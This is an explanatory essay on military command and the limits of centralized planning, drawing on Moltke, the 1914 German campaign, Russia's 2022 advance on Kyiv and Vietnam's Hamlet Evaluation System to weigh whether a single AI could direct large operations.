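# Mission command, effects-based operations and the limits of centralized military planning

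## Plans, orders and the question of central direction

Military command is the direction of armed forces by officers who hold legal authority over them. Even a small war involves thousands of people who cannot see one another, using equipment that breaks down, against an enemy who is trying to stop them. Since at least the nineteenth century, armies have argued about how much of this activity one headquarters should plan and direct. Some have relied on detailed plans and close supervision from the top. Most Western armies now profess mission command, in which the superior states the task and its purpose and leaves the method to the subordinate. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken up the question, asking whether one very capable system could run a large operation from the centre. Some of them cite military experience as evidence that it could not.

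### Strategy, operations and tactics

Soldiers sort decisions by scale into strategic, operational and tactical levels, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* gives a standard account of them. Strategy links a government's aims to the use of its forces, usually over years. Operations are the campaigns that serve the strategy, and a commander at this level can raise or lower a campaign's intensity by changing the number, kind and place of the fights within it. Tactics concern the fights themselves. A cabinet that decides to drive an invader out of a province makes a strategic decision. A general who chooses to attack across a river in the east and only hold in the west makes an operational one, and a captain who picks which side of a farmhouse to approach makes a tactical one.

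In practice the levels overlap. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that political necessity sometimes leads the strategic level to direct a single tactical action, bypassing the commanders in between. This happens when a head of government follows a hostage rescue minute by minute and approves each stage.

Armies also build their units in layers, and each unit contains several of the next size down. A platoon has about 30 soldiers, a company 100 to 200, a battalion 500 to 1,000, a brigade several thousand and a division 10,000 or more, though the numbers vary by country. A unit's commander normally gives orders to the commanders one level down, who then give orders to the commanders below them.

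### Command, control and the staff

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, defines command as the authority that an officer lawfully holds over subordinates through rank or appointment. This authority belongs to a person, never to a headquarters. Commanders may delegate authority to make decisions, but they remain responsible for the results. Control means regulating the force so that its actions fit the commander's intent. The Army regards command as more art than science and control as the reverse, because control deals largely with measurable things, such as rates of movement, consumption of supplies and the effects of weapons.

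The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) gives a different account, in which command flows down as decisions and orders, and control flows back as information about the gap between the goal and the current situation. By that definition, a general whose troops obey but send no reports has command but almost no control. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by timing. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control changes those conditions as events unfold. This definition doesn't specify who or what performs either function, which makes it useful for questions about machines.

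No commander of a brigade or a division can do this work alone. A staff of officers and specialists, divided into sections such as intelligence, operations, supply and communications, gathers information, works out options and drafts orders. Staff officers advise the commander and issue orders only in the commander's name. Much of their skill lies in turning facts into something a commander can use. The Marine Corps manual opens with a fictional battle in which a new intelligence officer begins a briefing with the expected rainfall. The colonel interrupts to ask whether the helicopters can fly in it and whether the tanks will get stuck.

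The modern staff descends from Napoleon's field headquarters. It still resembles that headquarters in form and function, according to American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), by a scholar and U.S. Army reserve officer. It has also grown so large that coordinating it is a burden in itself, so adding people to a headquarters does not proportionally increase its capacity to direct a battle.

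### How a plan becomes orders, and how reports come back

Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* lists the seven steps a U.S. Army staff follows when it has enough time to plan. The staff receives a mission from the headquarters above and analyses it to establish what the unit must achieve, with what resources, by when and against whom. It then develops several courses of action, or candidate plans, and tests them by war-gaming, in which officers talk or play through the enemy's likely responses move by move. It compares the results, the commander approves one course of action, and the staff writes the order.

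The order gives each subordinate unit its task and shows how that task fits with what its neighbours are doing. It also includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired end state, so that subordinates can act when the plan no longer fits. Each subordinate headquarters then takes the order as its mission and makes a plan at its own scale. A division's plan may give a brigade a river to cross and a deadline, the brigade's plan may give a battalion a stretch of bank, and the battalion's plan may give each company its boats. The overall plan is thus a stack of plans made by different headquarters, and an army can choose how much detail to settle at the top. The Marine Corps prefers to settle little there. Its manual, as quoted in *Why can't acquisition embrace military concepts of mission command?* (Lofgren, 2022), recommends pushing both decisions and the planning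 of execution down to the lowest possible level.

Once the operation starts, units report their position, losses, remaining ammunition and what the enemy is doing back up the chain of command. The staff compares these reports with the plan and, where they differ, the commander issues a fragmentary order, which changes some parts of the original order and leaves the rest in force. Planning therefore continues throughout the operation. The U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0*, an earlier manual on the conduct of operations, describes planning, preparing, executing and assessing as activities that overlap and recur. Staffs also prepare "branches", which are variations on the plan for foreseeable changes, and "sequels", which are plans for what comes after success or failure. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's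 main force, and armies have these procedures for revising plans because they broadly accept his point.

### Three meanings of "centralized"

People who call an army centralized may mean any of three things. Central planning means that one body makes the plan. Central decision-making means that one body decides what to do when events depart from the plan. Control of each action means that one body tells every unit, or every soldier, what to do next.

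A hypothetical brigade of three battalions must cross a river at night and seize the ridge beyond. It has one bridge, which its engineers carry in sections on trucks. Under the plan, the first battalion crosses in boats at 03:00, the engineers build the bridge behind it, the second battalion drives over at 05:00, and the third fires from the near bank and then follows. At 04:00 the engineers find that the far bank is too soft for vehicles. The ground is firmer 800 metres downstream, and someone has to decide whether to move the bridge. The brigade could divide the work in at least four ways.

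| Arrangement | Who writes the plan | Who decides whether to move the bridge | Who chooses where each boat lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planning only | Brigade | First battalion | Company commanders |
| Central planning and central decision | Brigade | Brigade | Company commanders |
| Central decision only | Each battalion, for its own part | Brigade | Company commanders |
| Control of each action | Brigade | Brigade | Brigade |

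There is good reason to plan the crossing in one place, because battalions that plan separately may all count on having the only bridge at 05:00. The decision at 04:00 is harder to assign. The commander of the first battalion can look at the bank and could act within minutes. But moving the bridge also changes the route of the second battalion and the targets of the third, and the brigade headquarters is more likely to know what that would disrupt. Nobody at brigade can improve on a company commander's choice of landing place by looking at a map in the dark.

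The U.S. Army manual lists river crossings ("wet gap crossings") among the operations that may need more centralized control, along with air assaults and the breaching of obstacles. These operations require several units to act together within a short time. The manual advises looser control in a pursuit, because openings appear without warning as the enemy retreats and close coordination would waste them. Risk, training and trust between commanders also affect the choice. The brigade in the example might therefore control its crossing tightly and its advance from the ridge loosely, even though the same people carry out both within a few hours. Even during the crossing, the Army expects subordinates to use their initiative when an order no longer makes sense.

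Commanders can control each action through live instructions or through a timetable that leaves nothing open. The Marine Corps story includes both. A battalion commander, watching unit symbols on a touch screen, orders a single platoon up a small valley that looks like a good approach. The lieutenant on the spot finds the valley full of thorns, and her leading squad has already seen a better route 200 yards ahead. Later she reports that the hill she is about to attack is deserted, and her superiors shell it on schedule anyway. The Marine Corps wrote the story to argue against this style of command, so it isn't evidence, but it does illustrate that control of each action always depends on central decisions or very detailed central planning. Commanders can use either of these without controlling each action.

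Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe the range from centralized to decentralized command in terms of decision rights, meaning who has the authority to decide what. At one end a single person holds them all, and at the other everyone holds them equally. They find few institutions at either end, and most forces mix the two. They adopt the scheme of David Alberts and Richard Hayes, which separates decision rights from who communicates with whom and who knows what. The separation matters because centralized information makes centralized decisions easier but does not require them. A headquarters can collect every report in the force, and see more than any of its subordinates, while leaving nearly all decisions to them.

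"Central direction" can mean central planning, central decision-making or both, and an argument for or against it is hard to assess until its author says which.

### The argument about a single directing intelligence

The argument for having a machine direct operations centrally starts with how much information it could handle. A human commander can read only a small part of the incoming information and attend to one or two problems at a time, and the lower layers of headquarters exist partly to share that work. A system that could read every report at once, track the whole operation and draft consistent orders for every unit would seem to need fewer layers, or none.

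Military Strategy Magazine reports speculation that commanders will become the agents of advanced AI systems. Jack Shanahan, a retired U.S. Air Force general, describes a more moderate future in one of the three scenarios for 2035 in *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024). AI helps to plan at all levels in real time and examines hundreds of courses of action, but human commanders at the operational and tactical levels still select and authorize what happens, so there is no single directing mind. Programmes under way are more modest still. The "Agent Network" that the U.S. Department of War launched in June 2026 is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer options to commanders.

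The idea of "one mind" is also somewhat ambiguous, because software can run in many copies. If a copy of the same system sat with each battalion at the river and acted on what it could observe there, the brigade's decisions would be made locally, however alike the copies were. If all the copies sent their observations to one place and waited for an answer, the decisions would be made centrally. The sceptic's argument applies most directly to the second design.

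That argument appears in various forms, usually compressed into a remark about plans and enemies. Written out, it has seven steps.

1. War departs from plans. The enemy reacts, accidents accumulate, and a plan made beforehand soon stops fitting, so someone must take new decisions during execution.
2. The knowledge those decisions need is mostly with the units on the spot. What reaches headquarters is late, incomplete and sometimes false.
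3. Subordinates who understand the purpose of an operation can use that local knowledge well, and can keep their actions consistent with one another without detailed instructions.
4. Sending reports up and orders down takes time. A force that waits for the centre will act more slowly than an enemy whose units decide for themselves, and will suffer for it.
5. Better analysis at the centre cannot make up for this, because nobody can predict reliably how an enemy will respond to a given action. The United States tried to plan on the basis of such predictions, under the name of effects-based operations, and its Joint Forces Command dropped the method in 2008.
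6. These difficulties come from war itself, and not from the limits of the human beings who have so far held command.
7. Therefore a single intelligence, however capable, could not direct a large operation from the centre as well as a force that leaves many decisions to its parts.

Steps 1 and 5 count against relying on a central plan, while steps 2, 3 and 4 count against central decision-making and, more strongly, against central control of each action. Someone could accept every step and still want one headquarters to plan the river crossing. The steps can also fail separately. For instance, faster communications would weaken step 4 but not step 5.

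Step 6 extends the argument from generals to machines. Military history is least able to settle this step, because every commander in it was human. The U.S. Army justifies mission command partly on the ground that no single person is ever well enough informed to make every important decision, or able to keep up with the number of decisions that combat requires. A machine might keep up far better than a general, but it would still depend on what units can observe and report, and processing reports faster doesn't supply the ones that never arrived. The U.S. Marine Corps cited a third limit in 1996, when it wrote that human judgment, intuition and imagination were far superior to the analytical power of any computer. That claim was about the computers of the time and may not hold for today's.

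## Why plans fail on contact with the enemy

Soldiers usually shorten Moltke's remark to "no plan survives contact with the enemy". It comes from his 1871 essay "On Strategy". In Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell's translation, reproduced on the quotation site WIST, Moltke argues that the result of each battle is the basis for the next strategic decision. Victory or defeat changes the situation so much that "no human acumen" can see beyond the first battle. This is narrower than the slogan, because the passage does not argue against planning up to that battle.

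Moltke planned the opening of his war against France closely, with a railway deployment timed to the hour. Koehler, a German officer who studied Moltke's methods at the Canadian Forces College, writes that he considered every detail during preparation but insisted on flexibility once the campaign began. In *Moltke (the Elder) on Strategy* (2008), an extract posted by the Washington think tank CNAS, Moltke calls strategy "a system of ad hoc expedients".

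Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who left *On War* unfinished when he died in 1831, was as interested in what upsets plans between battles as in what upsets them during battle. He called this friction, which Pfitzner (2022), in *War Without Policy*, defines as the tendency of unpredictable difficulties to mount up until simple actions become hard. Clausewitz's example is a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a day's journey in four or five hours. At the next post station there are no fresh horses, or only bad ones. Hills, poor roads and nightfall follow, and the traveller is glad to find any lodging. A battalion on the march can be delayed in many more ways, because it consists of hundreds of people and any of them can hold it up. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

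Clausewitz added uncertainty and chance to friction. He estimated that three quarters of what a commander must act on lies in a fog, and that accidents keep changing the rest. He thought war was the human activity most like a game of cards. He drew these observations from his experience in the Napoleonic Wars and did not try to measure them. At least three separate causes lie behind them, and a better planner would overcome some more than others.

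### The enemy chooses

Suppose an operation has six stages, and the enemy can respond to each in five ways. After one stage there are five possible situations, after two there are 25, and after six there are 5⁶, or 15,625. A staff that prepared a reply to every possible response at every stage would have to write 19,530 replies. In practice, it plans for one expected sequence of responses and prepares a few variations. If it predicts each response correctly four times out of five, and each prediction is independent of the others, the chance of predicting all six correctly is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent.

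The number of branches overstates the problem, since many of the responses would be foolish and others would lead to similar situations. If there is a 95 percent chance at each stage that the enemy will choose one of two responses, a staff needs to plan only 2⁶, or 64, branches, and one of them will match what the enemy does about 74 percent of the time. A computer could easily handle all 15,625.

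It could do so only if somebody had listed the right five options. An enemy may do something that isn't on the list, and may choose it for that reason. Unlike the weather, an enemy who discovers or guesses the plan changes in response to it. More computing power helps planners handle more branches, but it helps much less against an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable.

### Delays spread between units

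Plans can also fail with little enemy interference. If ten units must all be in place before an attack starts, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent. With twenty units, it falls to 36 percent. Real delays are correlated, because rain that slows one column also slows its neighbours. This makes an on-time start somewhat more likely than the calculation implies, but when the start is delayed, many units are late together.

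Delays then spread from unit to unit through whatever they share. In the river crossing described earlier, the brigade has a single bridge. If the first battalion clears the far bank an hour late, the engineers start building an hour late, and the second battalion's vehicles queue on the approach road. The queue blocks ammunition trucks bound for the third battalion, which then has less ammunition to fire in support of the first.

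Planners can allow for the unexpected by including spare time, a second road or a reserve with no other task. Each has a drawback. For example, a spare hour also gives the enemy an hour, and troops held in reserve are missing from the attack. A plan that uses every unit and every minute achieves more if it works, but it is more likely to fail.

### Small differences can have large effects

It can be hard to judge which of two plans is better, as well as to foresee how a battle will unfold. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991), a study for the American research organization RAND, examined a simple computer model of combat in which each side sends in reinforcements according to the state of the battle. Adding strength to one side sometimes made the outcome worse for that side, and such reversals could be widespread. The study linked them to mathematical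 chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to large differences at the end, even though the rules are fixed and involve no chance.

An invented example shows how extra strength can hurt the side that has it. Blue and Red each call for reserves when their own losses reach 20 percent, and reserves take two hours to arrive. In one run, both sides reach that point at about the same time, their reserves arrive together, and Blue holds. In the next run, Blue starts with a few more guns. Red now loses men faster and Blue loses them more slowly, so Red calls for reserves earlier and Blue calls later. Red's reserves arrive first and break Blue's line.

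This matters when staffs use models to compare forces. According to the journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), few modellers claim to predict the result of a battle, but many claim to show which of two forces would do better. That claim holds only if adding strength never produces a worse result. Dewar and colleagues also showed that larger, more complex models can violate this condition, so adding detail may not fix the problem. Adding randomness may not fix it either. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, found that where a modeller adds randomness, and how much, can substantially change the results.

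The RAND team studied models, so its results don't prove that real battles are chaotic. A real commander who sees the line giving way can call for reserves earlier than the model's rule would allow. Nobody can refight a battle with ten more guns to see what changes, so it is unknown how often such small differences decide real battles, though they probably do so less often when one side is far stronger. The study is better evidence against trusting a model's ranking of two similar plans than against planning in general.

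### The German campaign of 1914

Germany's plan for a war on two fronts developed from a scheme that Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff, drew up in 1905. German History in Documents and Images describes the scheme: most of the army would sweep through Belgium and the Netherlands and defeat France quickly, while a much smaller force held off Russia. In 1913 Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, nephew of the Moltke who wrote "On Strategy", cancelled the alternative plan for a deployment in the east. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) notes that Germany could then no longer fight only Russia. Historians dispute how closely the army followed Schlieffen, and Zuber's *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011* defends the view that his scheme was never the real war plan. Either way, in August 1914 the army's right wing marched through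 Belgium towards Paris.

The enemy's choices upset the campaign almost at once. *Der Schlieffen Plan 1905*, from German History in Documents and Images, lists three things the Germans had not accounted for: strong Belgian resistance, the arrival of a British force in France and a rapid Russian advance into East Prussia. Pfitzner sees such omissions as a habit of German planners, who expected their soldiers to march enormous distances with very little supply and then give the enemy no chance to influence what happened.

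By 3 September the First Army, under Alexander von Kluck, was close to Paris but heading south-east past the city, which exposed its right flank. *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), a history blog, recounts how Joseph Galliéni, who commanded the Paris garrison, decided late that night to strike the flank if Kluck kept to his course. French airmen confirmed the next morning that Kluck had not changed direction. Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, at first held to his existing instructions but soon ordered a general counter-attack.

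Kluck turned west to meet the threat from Paris, and his army drew away from the Second Army on its left. Europa Games and Military History, a hobbyists' site, puts the gap at 30 miles. The British advanced into it, and both German armies retreated behind the river Aisne. A French decision began this, but the damage spread because the two German armies relied on each other for protection. Kluck's turn was a reasonable response to the threat he faced, but it endangered the Second Army. Supreme headquarters was the natural place to reconcile the two armies' needs, but *The Auftragstaktik Problem* reports that messages often took up to 24 hours and that the two right-wing armies depended on messengers and liaison officers to communicate with each other.

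Many German officers later blamed a much smaller cause. They believed victory was within reach until Richard Hentsch, a lieutenant colonel sent from headquarters, ordered the retreat. If they were right, a small difference had a large effect on the campaign. Their account is open to doubt, because the army was looking for someone to blame. *El labrador y la serpiente* notes that the German official history, usually restrained, loses its objectivity over Hentsch's mission and gives it about fifty pages. Stachelbeck (2016), in *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von*, describes how Schlieffen's admirers also made a scapegoat of the younger Moltke. They found it easier to explain the defeat by a single blunder than to accept that the plan had depended on the enemy's cooperation.

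### Russia's plan to take Kyiv

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, planning to overrun it in ten days and then occupy it. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, is the fullest account of the plan. It draws on captured Russian orders, but much of its data is secret and two of the four writers took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, so the group calls the work testimony rather than scholarship.

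Russia's invasion plan gave tasks to units as small as the battalion tactical group, a force of several hundred soldiers with its own tanks and artillery, and dealt with most of the practical problems of an occupation. The accompanying deception largely worked. About half of Ukraine's manoeuvre forces were in the east when the main attack came from Belarus, and north of Kyiv the Russians outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could have succeeded with competent execution.

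A very small group wrote the Russian invasion plan, which contained no alternative courses of action and no points at which commanders were to consider changing course. No independent team seems to have tested it by arguing the enemy's side. The Russians misjudged how Ukrainian society would react, but Zabrodskyi and colleagues consider that error much less serious than the lack of any sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong. The Ukrainians did several things the Russians had not planned for. Artillery and a counter-attack drove Russian airborne troops off the airfield at Hostomel, near Kyiv. Military cadets and their teachers formed new infantry battalions. The defenders used the waterworks on the small river Irpin to raise its level by 50 to 70 centimetres, which made it a serious obstacle.

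Delays spread quickly through the Russian columns. To preserve secrecy, most units received their orders a day or less before they crossed the border, and they lacked fuel, food, up-to-date maps and working communications. Many soldiers drove into towns with unloaded weapons. Units had no time to coordinate their routes, so many took the same roads, became mixed up and blocked the junctions. Their commanders had told them where to be and by when, but not how their task fitted the wider plan, so officers had little basis for improvising.

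*Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from the American think tank CSIS, also blames poor planning, poor logistics and low readiness. The fighting at Mariupol supports that explanation. The Russians expected fierce resistance there, and their officers knew the aim was to seize the city. After heavy early losses, they reorganized into assault groups and took the city, destroying much of it.

### The Prussian deployment of 1870

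One large, rigid plan did work almost as written. Moltke's *The Franco-German War of 1870-71* (2022 edition), which he wrote in 1887 and 1888, describes how the Prussian staff planned the army's move to the French frontier. The staff's tables listed each unit's starting point, day and hour of departure, length of journey, meal stops and where it would leave the train. The king ordered mobilization on the night of 16 July. Fourteen days later 300,000 men stood on the Rhine and beyond it, and by Moltke's account nobody had needed to change the original directions.

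Moltke was judging his own work, but his description of the French army suggests what the tables prevented. The French sent regiments to the frontier before their reservists and equipment had arrived. Reservists crowded the stations because their depots often did not know where the regiments were. Staff officers had maps of Germany but not of France. When the emperor reached Metz and ordered an advance, his marshals told him the army was not fit to advance.

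The causes that made the other two plans fail had little effect on this one. The trains ran through German territory, where the French could not easily interfere. Delays could still have spread, since thousands of movements shared a few lines, but the staff had refined the arrangements year by year and did not overload the railways. It left three corps, about 100,000 men, out of the first movement because there would be no trains for them for three weeks. Small differences also mattered less than they do in battle, because a ten-minute delay to one train usually had no further effect.

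The success ended roughly where Moltke, in his essay, says it should. He had planned only the advance to the frontier in detail, and friction appeared even before the first big battles. On 30 July he telegraphed the Third Army to move, but its headquarters preferred to wait for another corps and its supply wagons. Supply then broke down inside France. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Prussians had expected to use railheads in their own country and had no adequate plan for moving the railheads on to French lines. The troops lived largely off the land. Kelley (2022), in *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads*, finds that Prussia adopted only some of the American Civil War's railway lessons and otherwise fell back on older methods.

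### What planning still achieves

A plan that fails can still be worth making, because the commander has already thought through other possibilities. Before the 1870 war, Moltke could not know when the French would attack, so he worked out what he would do depending on the date. An attack by 25 July might cut through his unprepared formations. If the French had not attacked by 1 August, he expected to win a defensive campaign, and if they had not attacked by 4 August, he would attack.

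Ukraine's preparations in 2022 are a better test, because its plan was wrong too. Its generals expected the main attack in the east and ordered troops north only about seven hours before the invasion. Many units were not in position when it began. But Ukrainian officers had spent years thinking about how they would fight a Russian offensive, and units that met a Russian column usually knew what to do without instructions. Ukraine had also begun to disperse its ammunition a week before the invasion, and moved its aircraft and air defences hours before it. In the first 48 hours, the Russians struck about 75 percent of the fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 percent of the mobile ones. Dispersal was more useful than a precise forecast because it helped wherever the main attack came.

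The Russian command also recovered, though slowly. Its air force, flying from undamaged bases in Russia, changed tactics from the third day. Commanders called off a planned landing on the Black Sea coast. After five weeks they gave up on Kyiv and concentrated on the Donbas in the east, where they gained ground because they had more ammunition. The same high command had directed both efforts, but in the Donbas it was no longer following the original plan.

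The failure of a fixed plan therefore does not show that a headquarters able to replan would also fail. In the six-stage example, a staff that settles everything beforehand faces 15,625 possible sequences. One that waits for each enemy response before settling the next step faces five possibilities at a time. It must still look ahead, because bridges and ammunition take time to move, but it need not foresee the whole sequence. Moltke wrote "On Strategy" as the head of a central staff, and he expected someone to keep making new decisions after the first battle. The evidence from 1914 and 2022 strongly supports the first step of the sceptic's argument, that war departs from plans. Whether headquarters or the units on the spot should make the new decisions depends largely on what each knows at the time.

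## What headquarters can see of a battle

A headquarters learns about a battle mainly from reports, and every report loses something on its way up. In the river crossing described earlier, suppose a lieutenant sees six enemy vehicles behind a wood and thinks, from the noise, that they are about to leave. The company commander, who also has to report on other platoons, passes on only "six vehicles behind the wood". The battalion combines this with what its other companies have seen and reports an enemy company in the area. The brigade puts one symbol on its map. Nobody has made a mistake, and the brigade needs summaries because its staff could not follow every remark from nearly thirty platoons. But the lieutenant's guess that the vehicles were about to leave, which may have been the most useful part of the report, never reached the brigade.

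The symbol is also out of date. If the company, battalion and brigade each take ten minutes to check the report, it is half an hour old when it reaches the map, and vehicles travelling at 20 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away. The staff can wait for confirmation, but the information it already has becomes outdated in the meantime. The first chapter of the Marine Corps manual, *The Nature of Command and Control*, treats this conflict between certainty and time as the basic challenge of command. It also warns that too much information can do as much harm as too little.

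Orders based on old reports can be useless by the time they arrive. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, by Aleksandr Svechin's translator, Roger McDermott, gives an example from August 1915, when Svechin commanded a Russian regiment. Higher headquarters told him to stay forward and support the flank of a neighbouring corps, but his regiment had been withdrawing for hours when the order reached him. Division headquarters sent him what amounted to a reprimand. When he confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of the withdrawal and that headquarters had written the rebuke largely to protect itself in a dispute with another formation. Anyone who read only the paperwork would have thought the regiment had done wrong.

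Reports also depend on what superiors count. In Vietnam, parts of the US military used enemy deaths as a measure of success. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, warn that these figures were inflated and mixed civilians with insurgents. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined the accusation that the count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it.

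### Processing more information or needing less

The military historian Martin van Creveld argued in *Command in War* (1985) that a force with less information than its task requires can either process more information, which means more communication channels and a bigger headquarters, or arrange itself and its task so that it needs less. Czerwinski's *Coping with the Bounds*, a book that applies complexity theory to military affairs, quotes van Creveld's version of the second option, which is to divide the task into parts and give each to a force that can deal with it "on a semi-independent basis". Uncertainty remains, but no single headquarters has to resolve all of it.

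At the river, a brigade could process more information by putting an observer with a radio beside every company and deciding for itself when to move the bridge. It could instead reduce the information it needs by giving the engineers to the first battalion and letting that battalion move the bridge without asking. The other battalions, which also depend on the bridge, could then no longer be sure where it would be. Dividing a task is easiest when the parts do not share a scarce resource such as the bridge.

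Independence can also cause problems by itself. One of the business examples Czerwinski uses to support the rule is a design firm whose owners let their young staff run their own work. Most of the staff soon walked out. The Wall Street Journal article that Czerwinski reprints attributes this to the owners giving people authority without accountability, and reports that the firm did better after they hired a more varied staff and introduced performance reviews. A design firm is weak evidence about armies, but a general who delegates decisions also needs some way to find out how they turned out.

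In his chapter "The Helicopter and the Computer", van Creveld used American headquarters in Vietnam as his main example of a force that tried to process more information. Helicopters let senior officers watch the fighting in person. A company commander in a firefight might have his battalion, brigade and division commanders circling overhead, one above another, each wanting an explanation by radio. Headquarters also asked for so many reports that they clogged the system meant to carry them. In van Creveld's view, the demand for information was itself causing delay and confusion.

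According to the publisher's summary at the bookseller Powell's, he concluded more broadly that armies have usually improved command less by adopting advanced technology than by finding ways around the limits of the technology they had. He reached this conclusion by comparing historical cases, in all of which people had to read the reports. AI that summarizes reports could ease the overload he described, but it could not recover the lieutenant's guess, because the company commander never sent it.

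### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The best-documented attempt to give American headquarters in Vietnam a view of the whole country was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967. At first, US district advisers graded every hamlet from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy, working with South Vietnamese officials who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. They collected no data on hamlets controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. These hamlets made up about 3 percent of the monthly observations.

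A mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and, for each group, first treated the five possible grades as equally likely. It then used Bayes's rule to revise those probabilities with each answer. It multiplied the probability of each grade by the chance of getting that answer for a hamlet of that grade, then rescaled the results to add up to one.

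Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 percent of A hamlets report no attack in any month, along with 80 percent of B hamlets, 50 percent of C, 20 percent of D and 10 percent of E. A hamlet that reports no attack then has a 36 percent chance of being an A, and chances of 32, 20, 8 and 4 percent of being a B, C, D or E. The computer gave five points for an A, four for a B and so on down to one for an E, so this hamlet's expected score is 3.88, which rounds to 4, or B. If its officials also sleep there, as they do in 90 percent of A hamlets, 60 percent of B, 30 percent of C and 10 percent of D and E, the score rises to 4.40. That still rounds to B, although 4.51 would round to A.

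The computer combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until one remained. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. It never output the unrounded scores, and air planners saw only the final grade for each hamlet.

Dell and Querubin found that large changes in the grades went with real changes in security, but the details were more arbitrary. To set the probabilities for one group of questions, the designers surveyed officers in the field, whose estimates differed widely, then threw out the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. One former officer later wrote that overworked advisers answered hastily and inflated the scores to show progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that this was widespread, since scores tended to get worse during the years they studied. The historian Gregory Daddis mainly blamed headquarters, where people relied on the summary figures without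 asking what they implied about the policy.

### What the bombing did

Corps commanders planned most air strikes in advance, against a quota, and more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence. Planners considered a hamlet's letter grade among other things, which allowed Dell and Querubin to run something close to an experiment. Two hamlets with scores of 4.49 and 4.51 are practically the same, but planners saw a B and an A. If planners bombed the B hamlets more often, later differences between many such pairs are probably due to the bombing.

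The economists recreated the unrounded scores from answers on computer tapes, which survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM, and probability tables they found in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. Falling just below a threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, against an average of 28 percent. Hamlets just above and just below the thresholds had been similar beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody distributed them, falling below a threshold made no difference to bombing.

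The table gives the estimated effect of moving from no bombing to the average level over the rest of the American war.

| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organization active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
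| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

Guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so their increase was not only due to fighters moving in from elsewhere. The estimates are imprecise, and the standard error for guerrilla squads implies a range of about 5 to 49 points. Independently collected public opinion surveys and military records point in the same direction. The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade, not to those they would have bombed anyway because they had detailed intelligence about a target.

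Bombing a hamlet also made it less secure, which lowered its next score and made more bombing likely. A planner looking at the grades would have seen an insecure hamlet that seemed to need more strikes, but not that earlier strikes had helped to make it insecure.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a military boundary. The Marines, who commanded the region to the north, placed small units in villages to work with local forces and support schools and clinics, while the Army to the south relied on large raids and heavy firepower. Within 25 kilometres of the boundary, hamlets on the Marine side were 24 percentage points more likely to be classed as having good schooling and 56 points more likely to be classed as having good health care. The Viet Cong attacked them less, and armed Viet Cong were present less often, though the combined security measure showed no statistically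 significant difference. People in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans, but this comparison covers hamlets up to 100 kilometres from the boundary because too few of those surveyed were near it. Viet Cong attacks had been about equally common on both sides before the Marines came. Other differences between the two services, such as how long officers stayed in combat posts, may explain part of the gap.

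The first comparison tests bombing and the second tests two rival strategies, so neither tests centralization. A central headquarters could have used the same grades to keep aircraft away from villages, and local commanders with their own aircraft might have bombed just as much. The Marine strategy did make it easier to learn about insurgents, who were hard for outsiders, including headquarters, to find. Villagers often knew a great deal about them and could pass this on to soldiers living nearby.

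Central analysis could also reveal failure. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who brought much of this quantitative reporting into the Pentagon, at first supported American involvement in Vietnam. But unfavourable evidence mounted, and by 1966, before the hamlet grades existed, he was urging President Johnson to look for a way out.

### Live video and shared maps in Ukraine

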